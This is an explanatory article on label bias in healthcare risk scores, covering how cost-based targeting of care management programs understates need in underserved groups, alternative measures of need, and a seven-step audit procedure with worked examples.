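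In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), some of whom work for the Coalition, looked for patients whom the program did help. Some patients took part much more than others, and these active participants might have done better anyway, so comparing them with the whole control group would be unfair. The researchers trained a model to predict participation from information collected before random assignment, then applied it to both groups. This let them compare program patients who were likely to take part with control patients who would have been likely to.

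Among the 156 patients most likely to take part, 19.0% of the program group and 31.2% of the control group returned to hospital within 30 days. The trial's main outcome was readmission within 180 days, which occurred in 53.2% of the program group and 66.2% of the control group, but that difference could be due to chance (adjusted odds ratio 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 1.15). The researchers chose their definition of participation after the trial and tested several outcomes in progressively smaller groups, so these results support running another trial more than they prove a benefit.

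The likely participants had fewer recent admissions than the whole sample (2.0 compared with 2.7), but more of them had chronic lung disease (68% compared with 45%), so they weren't clearly healthier. They were less often homeless, and none had been arrested in the previous six months. A score that predicted benefit from these data would probably rank homeless patients low because staff had trouble staying in touch with them. Yang, Wiest and colleagues suggest that programs could either select people who are likely to engage or find better ways to reach the others. Ranking by benefit treats the program's current weaknesses as fixed, which is a serious drawback if they affect some groups more than others.

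### Predicting who will benefit

In Washington State, Sheth and colleagues tried ranking patients by predicted benefit. Their study covered 9,266 adults on Medicaid, all in the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. From May to August 2024, every clinic ranked these patients by risk. In September, one group of clinics began ranking them by how much care management was expected to reduce their visits, while the other clinics kept ranking by risk. The staff who contacted patients didn't know which method had produced their lists.

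The benefit model was a *causal forest*, a collection of decision trees that search for kinds of patients in whom an intervention's apparent effect is unusually large or small. It learned from earlier patients who had or hadn't engaged with the program. To evaluate the new ranking, Sheth and colleagues compared changes over time:

effect = (after − before, clinics that switched) − (after − before, other clinics)

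Visits fell by 92.4 more per 1,000 patients per month in the clinics that switched. Among the 2,845 patients who engaged with the program, the additional drop was 208.4.

These effects are large, but there are reasons to doubt that the ranking caused all of them. The health system and Waymark, the company that runs the program, chose which clinics would switch, and some of the researchers work for Waymark. The follow-up lasted only four months. Also, engaged patients were 31% of the total, so a reduction of 208.4 among them would lower the overall rate by about 64, but the estimated overall reduction was 92.4. Patients the program never engaged therefore seem to have improved too, which suggests that something else differed between the clinics.

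Even if the effect is real, the study doesn't support abandoning need as a target. Both methods first selected the highest-risk patients, and predicted benefit only changed their order.

Allocating help by hospital, neighborhood or school may sometimes work better than ranking individuals. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare individual predictions with averages for these units. Individual predictions did better only when differences between units were small and the budget was large. A program with few nurses in a city with large differences between neighborhoods might therefore do more good by sending them to the neediest ones. This result is theoretical, and the study did not test it on care management.

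### Does a fairer label matter if the program does little?

The Camden result raises an objection to correcting cost-based scores. If care management doesn't improve patients' health, a better label only changes who receives a service that doesn't work. The money and attention might do more good in housing, primary care or a different program.

This objection is not decisive, because the evidence on whether such programs help patients is mixed. Sheth and colleagues cite randomized trials in California, Tennessee and Philadelphia that found large reductions in emergency visits and hospital stays, as well as several that found little or no effect. *Predictive analytics and tailored interventions improve clinical outcomes in older adults* reports another trial, in which 11 patients in the intervention group were readmitted a total of 14 times within 180 days, compared with 18 patients and 32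 readmissions in the control group. The estimated readmission rate was 53% lower with the intervention. Only about one in ten control patients went back to hospital, compared with six in ten in Camden. The numbers are small, but prediction and tailored help seem to have worked for these lower-risk patients.

Programs can also help in ways that readmissions don't measure. The Camden program raised enrollment in food assistance by 4.6 percentage points, according to the Camden Coalition's *Randomized controlled trial* page. Help with affording food or finding a doctor is valuable to a patient who needs it, even if she returns to hospital.

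The label may also affect whether a program works. If a cost-based score fills the program with people like the man on the $80,000 drug, a trial will find little benefit, even though the same nurses might have helped the woman on insulin. The objection therefore doesn't justify keeping a biased label, but a health system should test its program as well as its score, because choosing patients more fairly won't help them if the service is ineffective.

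For most programs, need is probably the best available target to start with. It is closer to the program's purpose than cost is, and a health system can measure it before running a trial.

### Six ways to measure need

Every measure of need is itself a proxy, and the six most common ones fail in different ways.

| Measure | What it captures | Who is missing | Which way it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
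| Active chronic conditions | The number of long-term illnesses that doctors have recorded | People with undiagnosed illness | Too low for people who rarely see a doctor |
| Laboratory values and blood pressure | The severity of particular illnesses | People whom nobody tested | Too low if "untested" counts as normal; too high if doctors test mainly people who seem ill |
| Avoidable admissions | Deterioration that earlier care might have prevented | Ill people who stay away from hospital | Too high where outpatient care is poor; too low where hospitals are hard to reach |
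| Death | The gravest result of illness | People with disabling illnesses that seldom kill | Too low for younger people and for pain or depression |
| Self-reported health | Pain, tiredness and illness that no doctor has identified | People who don't answer surveys | Either way, because people judge their health by different standards |
| Daily functioning | Whether a person can wash, walk or shop without help | People whom nobody has assessed | Too low for illnesses that don't yet cause symptoms |

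A count of chronic conditions is the easiest of these measures to get because claims already include diagnoses, but it ignores severity. A patient who sees five specialists also has more chances to be diagnosed than an equally ill patient who sees none.

Laboratory values show severity, which a count leaves out, but they can mislead when treatment has worked. A woman whose insulin keeps her blood sugar normal still needs insulin and regular care. Missing tests are a bigger problem. Adebamowo and colleagues describe research on training data that record untested patients as healthy, so a model learns who got tested as well as who was ill. If one group gets fewer tests, the model will underestimate that group's illness.

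Avoidable admissions are closer than the other measures to what a care management program is meant to prevent. According to Sheth and colleagues, earlier care might have prevented about 40% of acute visits among people on Medicaid. But the measure depends on local care as well as illness. *Effect of Medicaid accountable care on preventable emergency department and hospital admissions* found that a change in how Medicaid organized care was associated with 0.018 fewer preventable emergency visits per person per month in urban areas, but only 0.005 fewer in the most remote ones. Two equally ill patients can have different chances of an avoidable visit because of where they live. This is partly an advantage for a program meant to find people whom the health system is failing.

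Death is the measure that depends least on access to a doctor, because registries record nearly all deaths whether or not the person had been getting care. But few people die in any one year, and it is hard to predict which ones. In a study of older Americans on Medicare, summarized in Autor's slides, even people at the 95th percentile of predicted risk had only about a 25% chance of dying within a year, and fewer than one in ten of those who died had a predicted risk above 50%. Death is also a poor measure of need for a 40-year-old with severe arthritis and depression, who may need a great deal of help for decades.

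Patients' reports can reveal illness that clinical measures miss. Adebamowo and colleagues cite a study that used knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients felt. The predictions accounted for substantially more of the racial difference in pain than radiologists' standard grades did, so the X-rays showed painful damage that the grades left out. But self-ratings can also understate illness. In the Camden trial, 46% of patients rated their health as fair or better, although all of them had several chronic conditions and repeated hospital stays. People who have been ill for years may compare their health with how they felt last month, or with the health of sicker neighbors.

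Daily functioning often matters most for deciding what help to offer. About three-fifths of the Camden patients said they needed help getting around, which affects whether they can reach a clinic. Claims contain little information about functioning, so a health system usually has to ask patients directly. The people it fails to reach with a questionnaire may also be those who rarely come in for care.

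### What a diagnosis misses: the diabetes example

Counts of diagnoses, like spending, can understate need in groups that see doctors less often. To find out by how much, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on who went to the doctor.

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a federal study that combines interviews with laboratory tests, provides one for diabetes. It asks people whether a doctor has ever told them they have the disease, and it also tests their blood. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used data on 18,000 adults aged 18 to 70, collected between 2011 and 2018. They trained a model to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. Then they compared its predictions with a better label, which counted a person as having diabetes if either a doctor or the blood test had found it.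 (A blood test alone would miss people whose treatment has brought their blood sugar down to normal.)

The model underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, but the error was larger for Black, Asian and Hispanic adults than for White adults. At the same predicted risk, a larger share of them had diabetes. This is probably because they had less access to care, so their diabetes was less likely to have been diagnosed.

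This can change who gets help. Suppose two people each have a 2% risk of diabetes, but doctors have diagnosed 80% of cases in the first person's group and 65% in the second's. A model that predicts diagnoses correctly gives the first person a risk of 0.80 × 2% = 1.6% and the second 0.65 × 2% = 1.3%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues recommend screening at a threshold of 1.5%, based on earlier research. At that threshold, only the first person gets a test, although the second belongs to the group with more undiagnosed diabetes.

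The model made this error even though its inputs included race and ethnicity. Those inputs only helped it learn each group's rate of diagnosis more accurately.

Health systems rarely have a test that everyone has taken. They could test a random sample of patients, including people who haven't visited a clinic recently, but testing for every common illness would be expensive. They usually have to check one imperfect measure against another.

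### How a second imperfect measure can expose bias

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) found in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* that the validity of such a check depends partly on whether the measure results from need or causes it.

A hospital stay is usually a result of illness. Mhasawade and colleagues call such a measure unbiased if equally ill people have the same chance of each value whatever their group. The measure can be noisy, as long as the noise doesn't depend on the group. If an unbiased measure differs between groups of patients with the same risk score, those groups must also differ in need. But groups can differ in need without differing on the measure, because noise can hide the difference. In a simulation by Mhasawade and colleagues with 5,000 training and 5,000 test cases, the noisier of two unbiased measures showed a smaller gap between groups.

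Other measures come before the need they stand for, as high blood pressure comes before disability from a stroke. Suppose people with the same blood pressure have the same chance of later disability in every group. Then if people with the same score have the same distribution of blood pressure in each group, they will also have the same risk of disability in each group. But inferring a difference in disability from a difference in blood pressure requires further assumptions.

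Mhasawade and colleagues then tested the idea on the synthetic data from the 2019 study, with chronic conditions as the second measure. When they trained a cost model without race, White patients cost more and Black patients had more chronic conditions at the same score. When they added race, the difference in cost nearly disappeared but the difference in chronic conditions grew, so someone who checked only cost would have thought the second model was fairer.

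This test treats the count of chronic conditions as unbiased, which it probably isn't. The test can still work if the auditor knows which way the second measure errs. Let *H* be a patient's true number of conditions and *B* be 1 for the underserved group, as before. Suppose records miss *m* more conditions on average for that group:

*M* = *H* − *mB* + *u*

Here *M* is the number recorded, apart from any conditions that records miss equally in both groups, and *u* is random noise. If the noise averages the same in both groups at a given score, then

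true gap = recorded gap + *m*

If records missed half a condition more for Black patients, the gap of 1.0 condition at the 2019 study's automatic-identification threshold was really 1.5.

Undercounting Black patients' conditions also makes a finding of no bias less convincing. In the test of Milliman's machine-learning model, Black beneficiaries with the highest scores had 0.2 fewer recorded conditions than White beneficiaries. If their records missed half a condition more than White beneficiaries' records did, they would actually have had 0.3 more.

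Some measures overstate the underserved group's illness, as avoidable admissions may if the group has poor outpatient care. A large gap in admissions could then be partly due to the measure's bias, but finding no gap would be reassuring. An auditor who has one measure that understates the group's illness and another that overstates it can sometimes put limits on the true gap. Two measures that err in the same direction, such as cost and recorded diagnoses, may give similar results and both be wrong.

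All of this requires some outside knowledge about how the measures go wrong. Mhasawade and colleagues say it is still an open question how to identify a biased measure without that knowledge or an unbiased measure to compare it with.

### Errors from the program's own decisions

The measure of need can also go wrong because the program itself changes what happens to patients. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, set out a framework that covers this problem along with ordinary mismeasurement. They identify five sources of error in a label, each of which has a counterpart in care management:

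- **Outcome measurement error:** the label differs systematically from the target, as cost differs from need.
- **Intervention effects:** the program changes the outcome that the model is trying to predict.
- **Selective labels:** the data show how an enrolled patient fared in the program, but not how she would have fared without it.
- **Selection bias:** earlier decisions favored some kinds of patients, so the data on enrolled and unenrolled patients describe different people.
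- **Confounding:** staff acted on something the data don't contain, such as learning that a patient lives alone, which also affects her health.

An intervention's effects can reverse how a model ranks two groups of patients. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% chance of an emergency stay without the program, and the program halves that chance. If half of them enroll, there will be 20 stays among the unenrolled patients and 10 among the enrolled, so a model trained on these records will estimate the group's risk at 30%. A second group has a 35% risk with or without the program. The model ranks the second group higher, although the first has the greater risk without the program and is the only one the program helps. This effect would have been tiny at the hospital in the 2019 study, because its program enrolled very few patients, but it could matter much more in a program that enrolls most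 of the people it identifies.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend separating the work into two steps. In the measurement step, the developer decides how to construct an estimate of the target from recorded data. In the prediction step, the developer trains a model to forecast that estimate:

measurement: *Ŷ*\* = *F*ₘ(*X*, *Z*, *D*, *Y*)

prediction: *Ŷ* = *F*ₚ(*X*)

*X* is the information available when the program uses the score, and *Z* is information that the developer has only during development, such as race in some systems. *D* is the earlier enrollment decision, and *Y* is one or more recorded outcomes, such as cost, diagnoses and hospital stays. *Ŷ*\* is the developer's estimate of need. A developer who trains directly on cost still takes the measurement step by assuming that need equals cost.

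Testing the model on patients held out of training evaluates only the prediction step. To evaluate the measurement step, Guerdan and colleagues suggest checking whether a model trained on one proxy also predicts other plausible proxies, and calculating how large the measurement error would have to be to change the conclusion.

They also recommend a thought experiment called the *Oracle Test*, which other researchers had proposed for risk scores in child welfare. The developer imagines a model that predicts the chosen label perfectly and asks what would still be wrong. If the label were next year's spending, the man on the $80,000 drug would still get the program's only place. The place would go to the woman with cancer if the label were recorded diagnoses, but a patient with undiagnosed diabetes would still look healthier than they are.

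## Auditing a risk score for label bias, step by step

The Oracle Test is a thought experiment, so a developer can run it before training anything. Once a health system has used a score for a year, it can also check the score against what happened to its patients. *To Stop Algorithmic Bias, We First Have to Define It* (Bembeneck, Nissan and Obermeyer, 2021) recommends two simple tests for this, each run separately for each group of patients. The first compares the score with the variable it predicts, and the second compares it with the target. A full audit has seven steps, including some before and after these tests.

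### Step 1: Record what the score is for

The analyst first writes down the score's purpose, target, label, users and threshold. For example, a hypothetical hospital scores 10,000 patients a year. The purpose is to choose patients for a care management program, the target is who will need the most care next year, and the label is next year's total cost. The users are nurses who phone the selected patients, and the threshold is the 95th percentile, which selects 500 patients a year.

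The purpose should come from documents written before the audit, such as the contract or the program's own description. Otherwise a vendor whose score does badly on need can say afterward that it was only ever meant to predict cost. The Brookings article advises organizations to keep a record like this for every algorithm they use, along with its source, its owner and the population it serves. (It calls the target the "ideal target" and the label the "actual target".)

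*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) offers a longer set of questions for this stage. The user defines what the model predicts and how staff will use it, gathers the published evidence on the model, and then answers 11 questions about six possible sources of bias. These are the label, the modeling choices, unrepresentative training data, inputs that differ in quality between groups, a lack of separate testing for each group, and how people respond to the score.

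The checklist was tried on four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days: LACE, HOSPITAL, HATRIX and a model in the Johns Hopkins ACG system. The label was a concern in all four because readmission reflects the care a patient received, which can differ from the care they needed. At the time, no published study had compared any of the four models' performance across racial or income groups.

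The checklist also revealed problems that the scores alone wouldn't show. The ACG developers used claims, which show only the prescriptions that patients filled. Many hospitals instead run the model on medical records, which show every prescription a doctor wrote. Black patients fill a smaller share of their prescriptions than White patients do, so switching data sources could affect the two groups differently. Hospitals usually treat a LACE score above 10 as high risk, although the evidence for that cutoff is mixed.

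LACE and HOSPITAL raised the most concerns and HATRIX the fewest, while ACG had the most unanswered questions. Wang and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of the models. Their answers depend on what others have published. A checklist also can't measure how large a bias is, so it is most useful for deciding what to test.

### Step 2: Join last year's scores to this year's outcomes

A score for year *t* uses data from year *t*−1, so the analyst matches the score to costs and illnesses in year *t*. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes how UC Davis Health, a Californian health system, audited its model for predicting hospital stays and emergency visits. The inputs came from the year ending in October 2021 and the outcomes from the following year.

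Each row of the joined file covers one patient for one year: an identifier, the score, the patient's group, cost, active chronic conditions, months of insurance coverage, and whether the patient enrolled in the program. The scores should be the ones staff saw, because a later rerun of the model would use claims that arrived after the program had chosen its patients.

The file should include everyone who had a score, even people with no bills, because some of them have the unmet need the audit is meant to find. The analyst should mark patients who died or switched insurers during the year and check whether the results change without them.

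### Steps 3 and 4: Compare cost, then need, at the same score

Suppose the invented hospital has 20,000 records from two years. A fifth belong to group B and the rest to group A.

| Score percentile | Records (A / B) | Average cost (A / B) | Average active conditions (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50th | 8,050 / 1,950 | $1,900 / $1,900 | 0.5 / 0.7 |
| 50th to 90th | 6,350 / 1,650 | $6,400 / $6,500 | 1.6 / 2.2 |
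| 90th to 95th | 790 / 210 | $17,900 / $18,200 | 3.0 / 3.8 |
| Top 5% | 810 / 190 | $36,200 / $35,900 | 4.3 / 5.3 |

Step 3 uses the cost column. The score passes because the two groups' costs are within 2% of each other at similar scores. Step 4 uses the last column, and the score fails because group B has more chronic conditions in every row. As in the 2019 study, counting the selected patients would not have revealed this, since group B makes up 20% of the records and 19% of those in the top 5%.

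The pass in step 3 is less certain than it looks. If costs in the top row have a standard deviation of $50,000, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about $7,900. Conditions vary much less than costs, so step 4 usually gives a clearer answer from the same number of patients.

An analyst can also run each comparison as a regression:

*Y* = *s*(*R*) + *γB* + *e*

*Y* is cost in step 3 and the number of conditions in step 4. *R* is the score, *s*(*R*) is a curve fitted to the average outcome at each score, and *B* is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. The coefficient *γ* is the average gap between group B and group A patients with the same score. In the invented data, *γ* for conditions would be about 0.43, because most patients have low scores, where the gap is small. The gap among patients who might get a place is about twice as large, so the analyst should also let *γ*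 vary with the score.

### Reading the two results together

| Cost at equal scores | Need at equal scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | No sign of label bias between these groups |
| Similar | Different | Label bias |
| Different | Similar | Errors in predicting cost offset the label's bias |
| Different | Different | Errors in predicting cost, label bias, or both |

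Even when the score passes both tests, a gap may exist if the records miss more of group B's illnesses.

When costs match and need doesn't, as in the invented hospital and the 2019 study, better predictions of cost won't help.

Correcting a score that fails on cost but passes on need can do harm if a program uses the score to choose patients. Suppose the model predicts higher costs for group B than its patients turn out to have, and this happens to make up for the care they don't receive. Correcting the cost predictions would lower group B's scores and create a gap in need between groups at the same score. The correction would still be right for a payment model.

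If the score fails both tests, the analyst can use the earlier formula, (*d* + Δ*C* − Δ*e*)/*b*, to separate the causes. Suppose group B's patients have 0.9 more conditions and cost $1,500 more than group A's at the same score. If each condition adds $3,000 to cost and the residuals are equal, the model's underprediction of cost accounts for 1,500/3,000 = 0.5 conditions, and label bias accounts for the other 0.4. If group B's patients had cost $1,500 less and still had 0.9 more conditions, the prediction error would have offset 0.5 conditions of label bias, which alone would have produced a gap of 1.4.

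### Why error rates can point the wrong way

Many audits compare error rates instead. Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, followed up the checklist by analyzing 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida. In Florida, the LACE readmission score failed to flag 71% of the White patients who returned to hospital and 60% of the Black patients who did. Among patients who didn't return, it wrongly flagged 12% of White patients and 18% of Black patients.

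Black patients had more chronic illness and longer hospital stays, so these figures may not show, as they appear to, that using LACE means overlooking White patients and wasting resources on Black patients. Wang and colleagues suggest that some White patients may have returned to hospital when their risk was not high, while some Black patients may have stayed away when they needed care. A flagged Black patient who was seriously ill but didn't come back would count as a false alarm. The data had no measure of unmet need, so Wang and colleagues couldn't test this explanation. Part of the pattern could also arise without any bias, because a larger share of a higher-risk group falls above any fixed cutoff.

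Two measures conflicted in the UC Davis audit. At the program's threshold, the model flagged 51.1% of the Black patients who later had an unplanned hospital stay and 39.2% of the White patients who did, which seems to favor Black patients. But at the same predicted risk, Black patients went to hospital more often than White patients, so their scores were too low relative to White patients' scores.

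Gupta and colleagues describe the predictions for Black patients as slightly better calibrated, because the model overestimated everyone's risk but overestimated Black patients' risk less. But the difference between groups is what matters for a program that ranks patients. The outcome in this audit was also use of care, so the audit was a version of step 3. A step 4 test might have found a larger gap.

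### Step 5: Estimate the gap at the threshold

The gap matters most near the threshold, where a slightly higher score would get a patient into the program. In the invented hospital, 400 records fall between the 94th and 96th percentiles. The 320 records from group A average 3.6 conditions and the 80 from group B average 4.5, so the gap is 0.9. If the number of conditions has a standard deviation of 2 in both groups, the standard error of the gap is

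2 × √(1/320 + 1/80) = 0.25

This gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.39. But the interval is too narrow, because it treats every record as a different person. Suppose the 400 records come from 200 patients who each appear in both years. Somebody with five chronic conditions this year will probably have about five next year, so the second record adds little information. With *m* records per patient and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). If *ρ* is 0.8, then

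0.25 × √1.8 = 0.34

and the interval runs from 0.24 to 1.56. Obermeyer and colleagues clustered their confidence intervals by patient for the same reason, since they had about two records for each person.

In practice, some patients appear more often than others, and resampling can account for this. A computer draws patients at random with replacement, keeps all of each patient's records, and recalculates the gap. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

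A wider band of scores makes the estimate more precise but includes patients who were never close to the cutoff. The analyst should choose the band before looking at the results. A hospital with two thresholds, like the one in the 2019 study, needs an estimate at each.

### Step 6: Simulate selection with equal need at the margin

The next step turns the gap into people. Ten invented patients compete for five places, which go to the five highest scores.

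| Patient | Score percentile | Group | Conditions | Chosen by score | After swaps | Ranked by conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | A | 6 | In | In | In |
| 2 | 98 | A | 3 | In | Out | Out |
| 3 | 97 | B | 6 | In | In | In |
| 4 | 96 | A | 2 | In | Out | Out |
| 5 | 95 | A | 4 | In | In | In |
| 6 | 94 | A | 5 | Out | Out | In |
| 7 | 93 | B | 5 | Out | In | In |
| 8 | 92 | A | 2 | Out | Out | Out |
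| 9 | 91 | B | 4 | Out | In | Out |
| 10 | 90 | B | 1 | Out | Out | Out |

To do the swaps by hand, the auditor compares the selected patient from group A who has the fewest conditions with the unselected patient from group B who has the most, and swaps them if the group B patient has more. Patient 7 in group B has five conditions and patient 4 in group A has two, so patient 7 takes patient 4's place. Patient 9, with four conditions, then replaces patient 2, who has three. In the next pair, patient 10 in group B has one condition and patient 5 in group A has four, so the swaps stop. Group B's share of the places has risen from one in five to three in five.

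The order of the swaps affects who gets in. If the analyst starts with the patients closest to the threshold, patient 7 replaces patient 5 and patient 9 replaces patient 4. Group B still ends up with three places, but patient 5 is removed instead of patient 2. An outsider can't reproduce the result unless the analyst states the order.

In the rule published by Obermeyer and colleagues, patients are swapped if *Hᵢ* > *Hⱼ*, where *i* is the White patient above the threshold and *j* is the Black patient below it. This works if a larger *H* means better health. An analyst who uses *H* for the number of conditions has to reverse the inequality, or the program will replace sicker patients with healthier ones.

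The swaps leave out patient 6, from group A, who has five conditions. Ranking all ten patients by number of conditions, with ties going to the higher score, admits patient 6 and gives group B two places. An audit should report both results, because the ranking better shows what selection by need would look like and the swaps allow a comparison with the 2019 study.

### Step 7: Report and decide

The report should give an outsider enough detail to repeat the audit. It should include the record from step 1, the number of patients dropped at each stage and why, the results of both tests with their intervals, the gap at the threshold, the swap rule and the code. The hospital can release the code with a synthetic data set, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

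Before anyone sees the results, the hospital should decide how large a gap it will tolerate. Suppose the invented hospital had set its limit at half a condition. Its estimate of 0.9 is over the limit, but the interval starts at 0.24, so the true gap could be smaller than the limit. Waiting for another year of data would narrow the interval, but it would leave the sicker patients out for another year. Since the best estimate is well above the limit, the hospital should probably start working on the score now. If an interval included zero but also included gaps larger than the limit, it wouldn't show that the score was fair.

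The UC Davis team kept its threshold, partly because staff couldn't contact more people. Instead, it changed its outreach, for example by trying patients at different times of the month. That may help patients the model has already flagged, but not those whose scores are too low. Gupta and colleagues report that a part-time statistical analyst can feasibly do such an audit, even for a model bought from a vendor.

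One audit isn't enough, because patients, prices and software change. Nakagomi (2026) objects in *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* that existing government assessments mostly examine systems before or at deployment and don't systematically track how the systems affect different groups' health. Nakagomi proposes a continuing assessment that names the indicators, the people responsible and the events that should trigger a new review. For a risk score, those events could include a new model version or a changed threshold.

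### When the program has changed the outcomes

An effective program can distort an audit as well as a model's training data, because enrolled patients look healthier by the time the analyst compares outcomes.

Suppose the invented program enrolled 30% of group A's patients near the threshold and 10% of group B's, and prevented one chronic condition from flaring up in each enrolled patient. The average number of active conditions would fall by 0.3 in group A and 0.1 in group B, so the audit would overstate the gap by 0.2. If nurses instead found one undiagnosed illness per enrolled patient, the audit would understate the gap by the same amount.

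Leaving out the enrolled patients doesn't solve this, because staff chose them for reasons related to their health. It's better to use scores from before the program began, or from clinics outside it. If neither exists, the analyst can repeat the calculation above with the largest effect that seems plausible and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Missing and guessed race data

The UC Davis audit dropped 21.6% of its patients because they lacked a risk score or information about gender, race or neighborhood. Gupta and colleagues found no substantive differences between these patients and the rest, but an analyst can't assume the same elsewhere. *Trends in Missing Race and Ethnicity Information After Imputation* estimates that people who left out their race when buying insurance on HealthCare.gov were disproportionately Black and Hispanic. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded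 Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* cites a study of coronavirus infections in which most racial differences were larger once the researchers accounted for missing data.

Health systems sometimes fill gaps in race and ethnicity data by guessing. A common method combines census data on surnames with data on where people live to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each group. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study of 24 states and Puerto Rico in which existing data sets, some of which used such methods, misclassified over 80% of people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* compared four methods on the records of children in Atlanta. The best one was right about race 84% of the time, but all four did worst on Hispanic ethnicity and the "Other" race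 category.

Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose 80% of the patients labeled as group B really belong to it, and so do 5% of those labeled as group A. If the mistakes have nothing to do with need, a true gap of 0.9 conditions will appear as

(0.80 − 0.05) × 0.9 = 0.68

Mistakes in guessing a patient's group may be related to need. A method that relies on addresses most accurately identifies people who live among others of the same group, and they may have worse access to care than members who live elsewhere. The analyst should therefore run the audit on self-reported data first, then check whether adding the guesses changes the result.

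### Small groups and overlapping groups

UC Davis had data on 415 American Indian or Alaska Native patients, of whom 25 had an unplanned hospital stay. The model flagged 48% of those 25, but the confidence interval ran from 28% to 69%, so the true rate could have been well below or well above that of White patients. Combining several years of data or working with other hospitals helps. Otherwise, the comparison is inconclusive.

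Testing many groups can produce false positives. If an analyst runs independent tests on 20 groups that have no real gaps, using the usual 5% cutoff, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will look significant. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes an audit that flagged five subgroups in a model for predicting deaths in intensive care. The audit had not adjusted for the number of comparisons, and the smaller groups' intervals overlapped the overall result. Flags like these are reasons to test the same groups again in new data.

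But testing only one characteristic at a time can hide a gap completely. In an extreme case, suppose a hospital has equal numbers of urban and rural patients in groups A and B. Compared with the average patient with the same score, the four kinds of patient have these differences in chronic conditions:

| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Group B | −0.6 | +0.6 |

Groups A and B both average zero, and so do urban and rural patients. An analyst who checked race and location separately would miss that rural patients in group B have 1.2 more conditions than rural patients in group A with the same score.

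Combining hospitals can hide differences in the same way. In Wang and colleagues' study, racial gaps in error rates were generally smaller at hospitals with more Black patients. In Florida hospitals where more than half the patients were Black, the gaps reversed for two of the models. An analyst should therefore name a few important combinations in advance, such as race by type of insurance, and report results for each hospital that has enough patients.

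### Laboratory tests that only some patients get

*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and White emergency patients at hospitals in Boston and Ann Arbor, matching visits by age, sex, main complaint and urgency rating on arrival. White patients were still more likely to get a complete blood count, by 1.7 percentage points in Boston and 2.0 in Ann Arbor. Black patients were more likely to get a troponin test, which detects heart damage, by 2.1 and 2.2 points.

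The direction therefore depends on the test, so an analyst can't apply the same correction to every test. Suppose 20% of patients in both groups have poorly controlled blood sugar, but doctors test a random 80% of group A and a random 60% of group B. If the analyst counts untested patients as normal, the rates will appear to be 16% and 12%, and group B will look healthier. Testing gaps of two points, like those in the matched emergency visits, would make the groups' rates differ by only 0.4 points. Outpatient testing rates could differ by more, since patients have to reach a clinic to be tested.

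Using only tested patients avoids that error but can make group B look sicker than it is, if doctors test its patients only when they seem very ill. Filling in the missing results with estimates doesn't avoid the problem, because Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, found that the choice of method affects how well a model works for marginalized groups. The analyst should report the share of patients tested in each group at each score, then compare the groups twice, once leaving out untested patients and once counting them as normal. If the results differ, the laboratory evidence can't settle the question.

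### Auditing without the model's internals

None of the seven steps requires the model's code or weights. As the Brookings article points out, an auditor needs only the scores and outcome data, so a vendor doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, an example from another area, tested a vendor's score for predicting which hospital patients will get worse and compared the results by race, ethnicity, sex and age.

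An outsider who doesn't know which label the developer used can get a hint from the test results. If two groups with equal scores have equal costs but unequal illness, the developer probably trained the model on cost or something close to it, though the tests can't prove this.

A list of selected patients is much less useful without their scores. Suppose a program correctly admits everyone with at least four conditions. Its three patients from group A have 4, 4 and 5 conditions, and its three from group B have 4, 7 and 8. The averages are 4.3 and 6.3, which looks like bias against group B, although the program applied the same rule to everyone. An outside auditor should therefore ask for the scores, or at least the rank of each patient near the threshold.

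### Comparing labels before training a model

Auditing a finished score requires at least a year of outcome data. A developer choosing between labels can get an earlier warning from AEquity, which *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested on 1,024 patients from the 2019 data.

AEquity uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses and then reconstructs each patient's data. For each candidate label, the developer divides the patients into high and low risk. Within each race and risk category, the developer trains the network on increasingly large samples and records the reconstruction error. The way the error changes with sample size gives an estimate of how many patients the network needs to learn the group's patterns. AEq is the base-2 logarithm of that number. If AEq differs greatly between Black and White patients in the same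 risk category, the label may identify different kinds of people in the two groups.

With total cost as the label, the AEq values of high-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). This means the network needed about 39% more patients to learn one group's patterns than the other's (2^0.47 ≈ 1.39). Avoidable cost also produced a significant difference. With active chronic conditions as the label, there was no clear difference (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). Among low-risk patients, all three labels produced differences, with the smallest for chronic conditions.

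These results agree with the 2019 study, but the right answer was already known. AEquity also measures how hard a group's data are to learn, which isn't the same as need. If every patient in group B had exactly one more condition than a matching patient in group A, the two groups' data might be equally easy to reconstruct, and AEquity could miss the difference in need.

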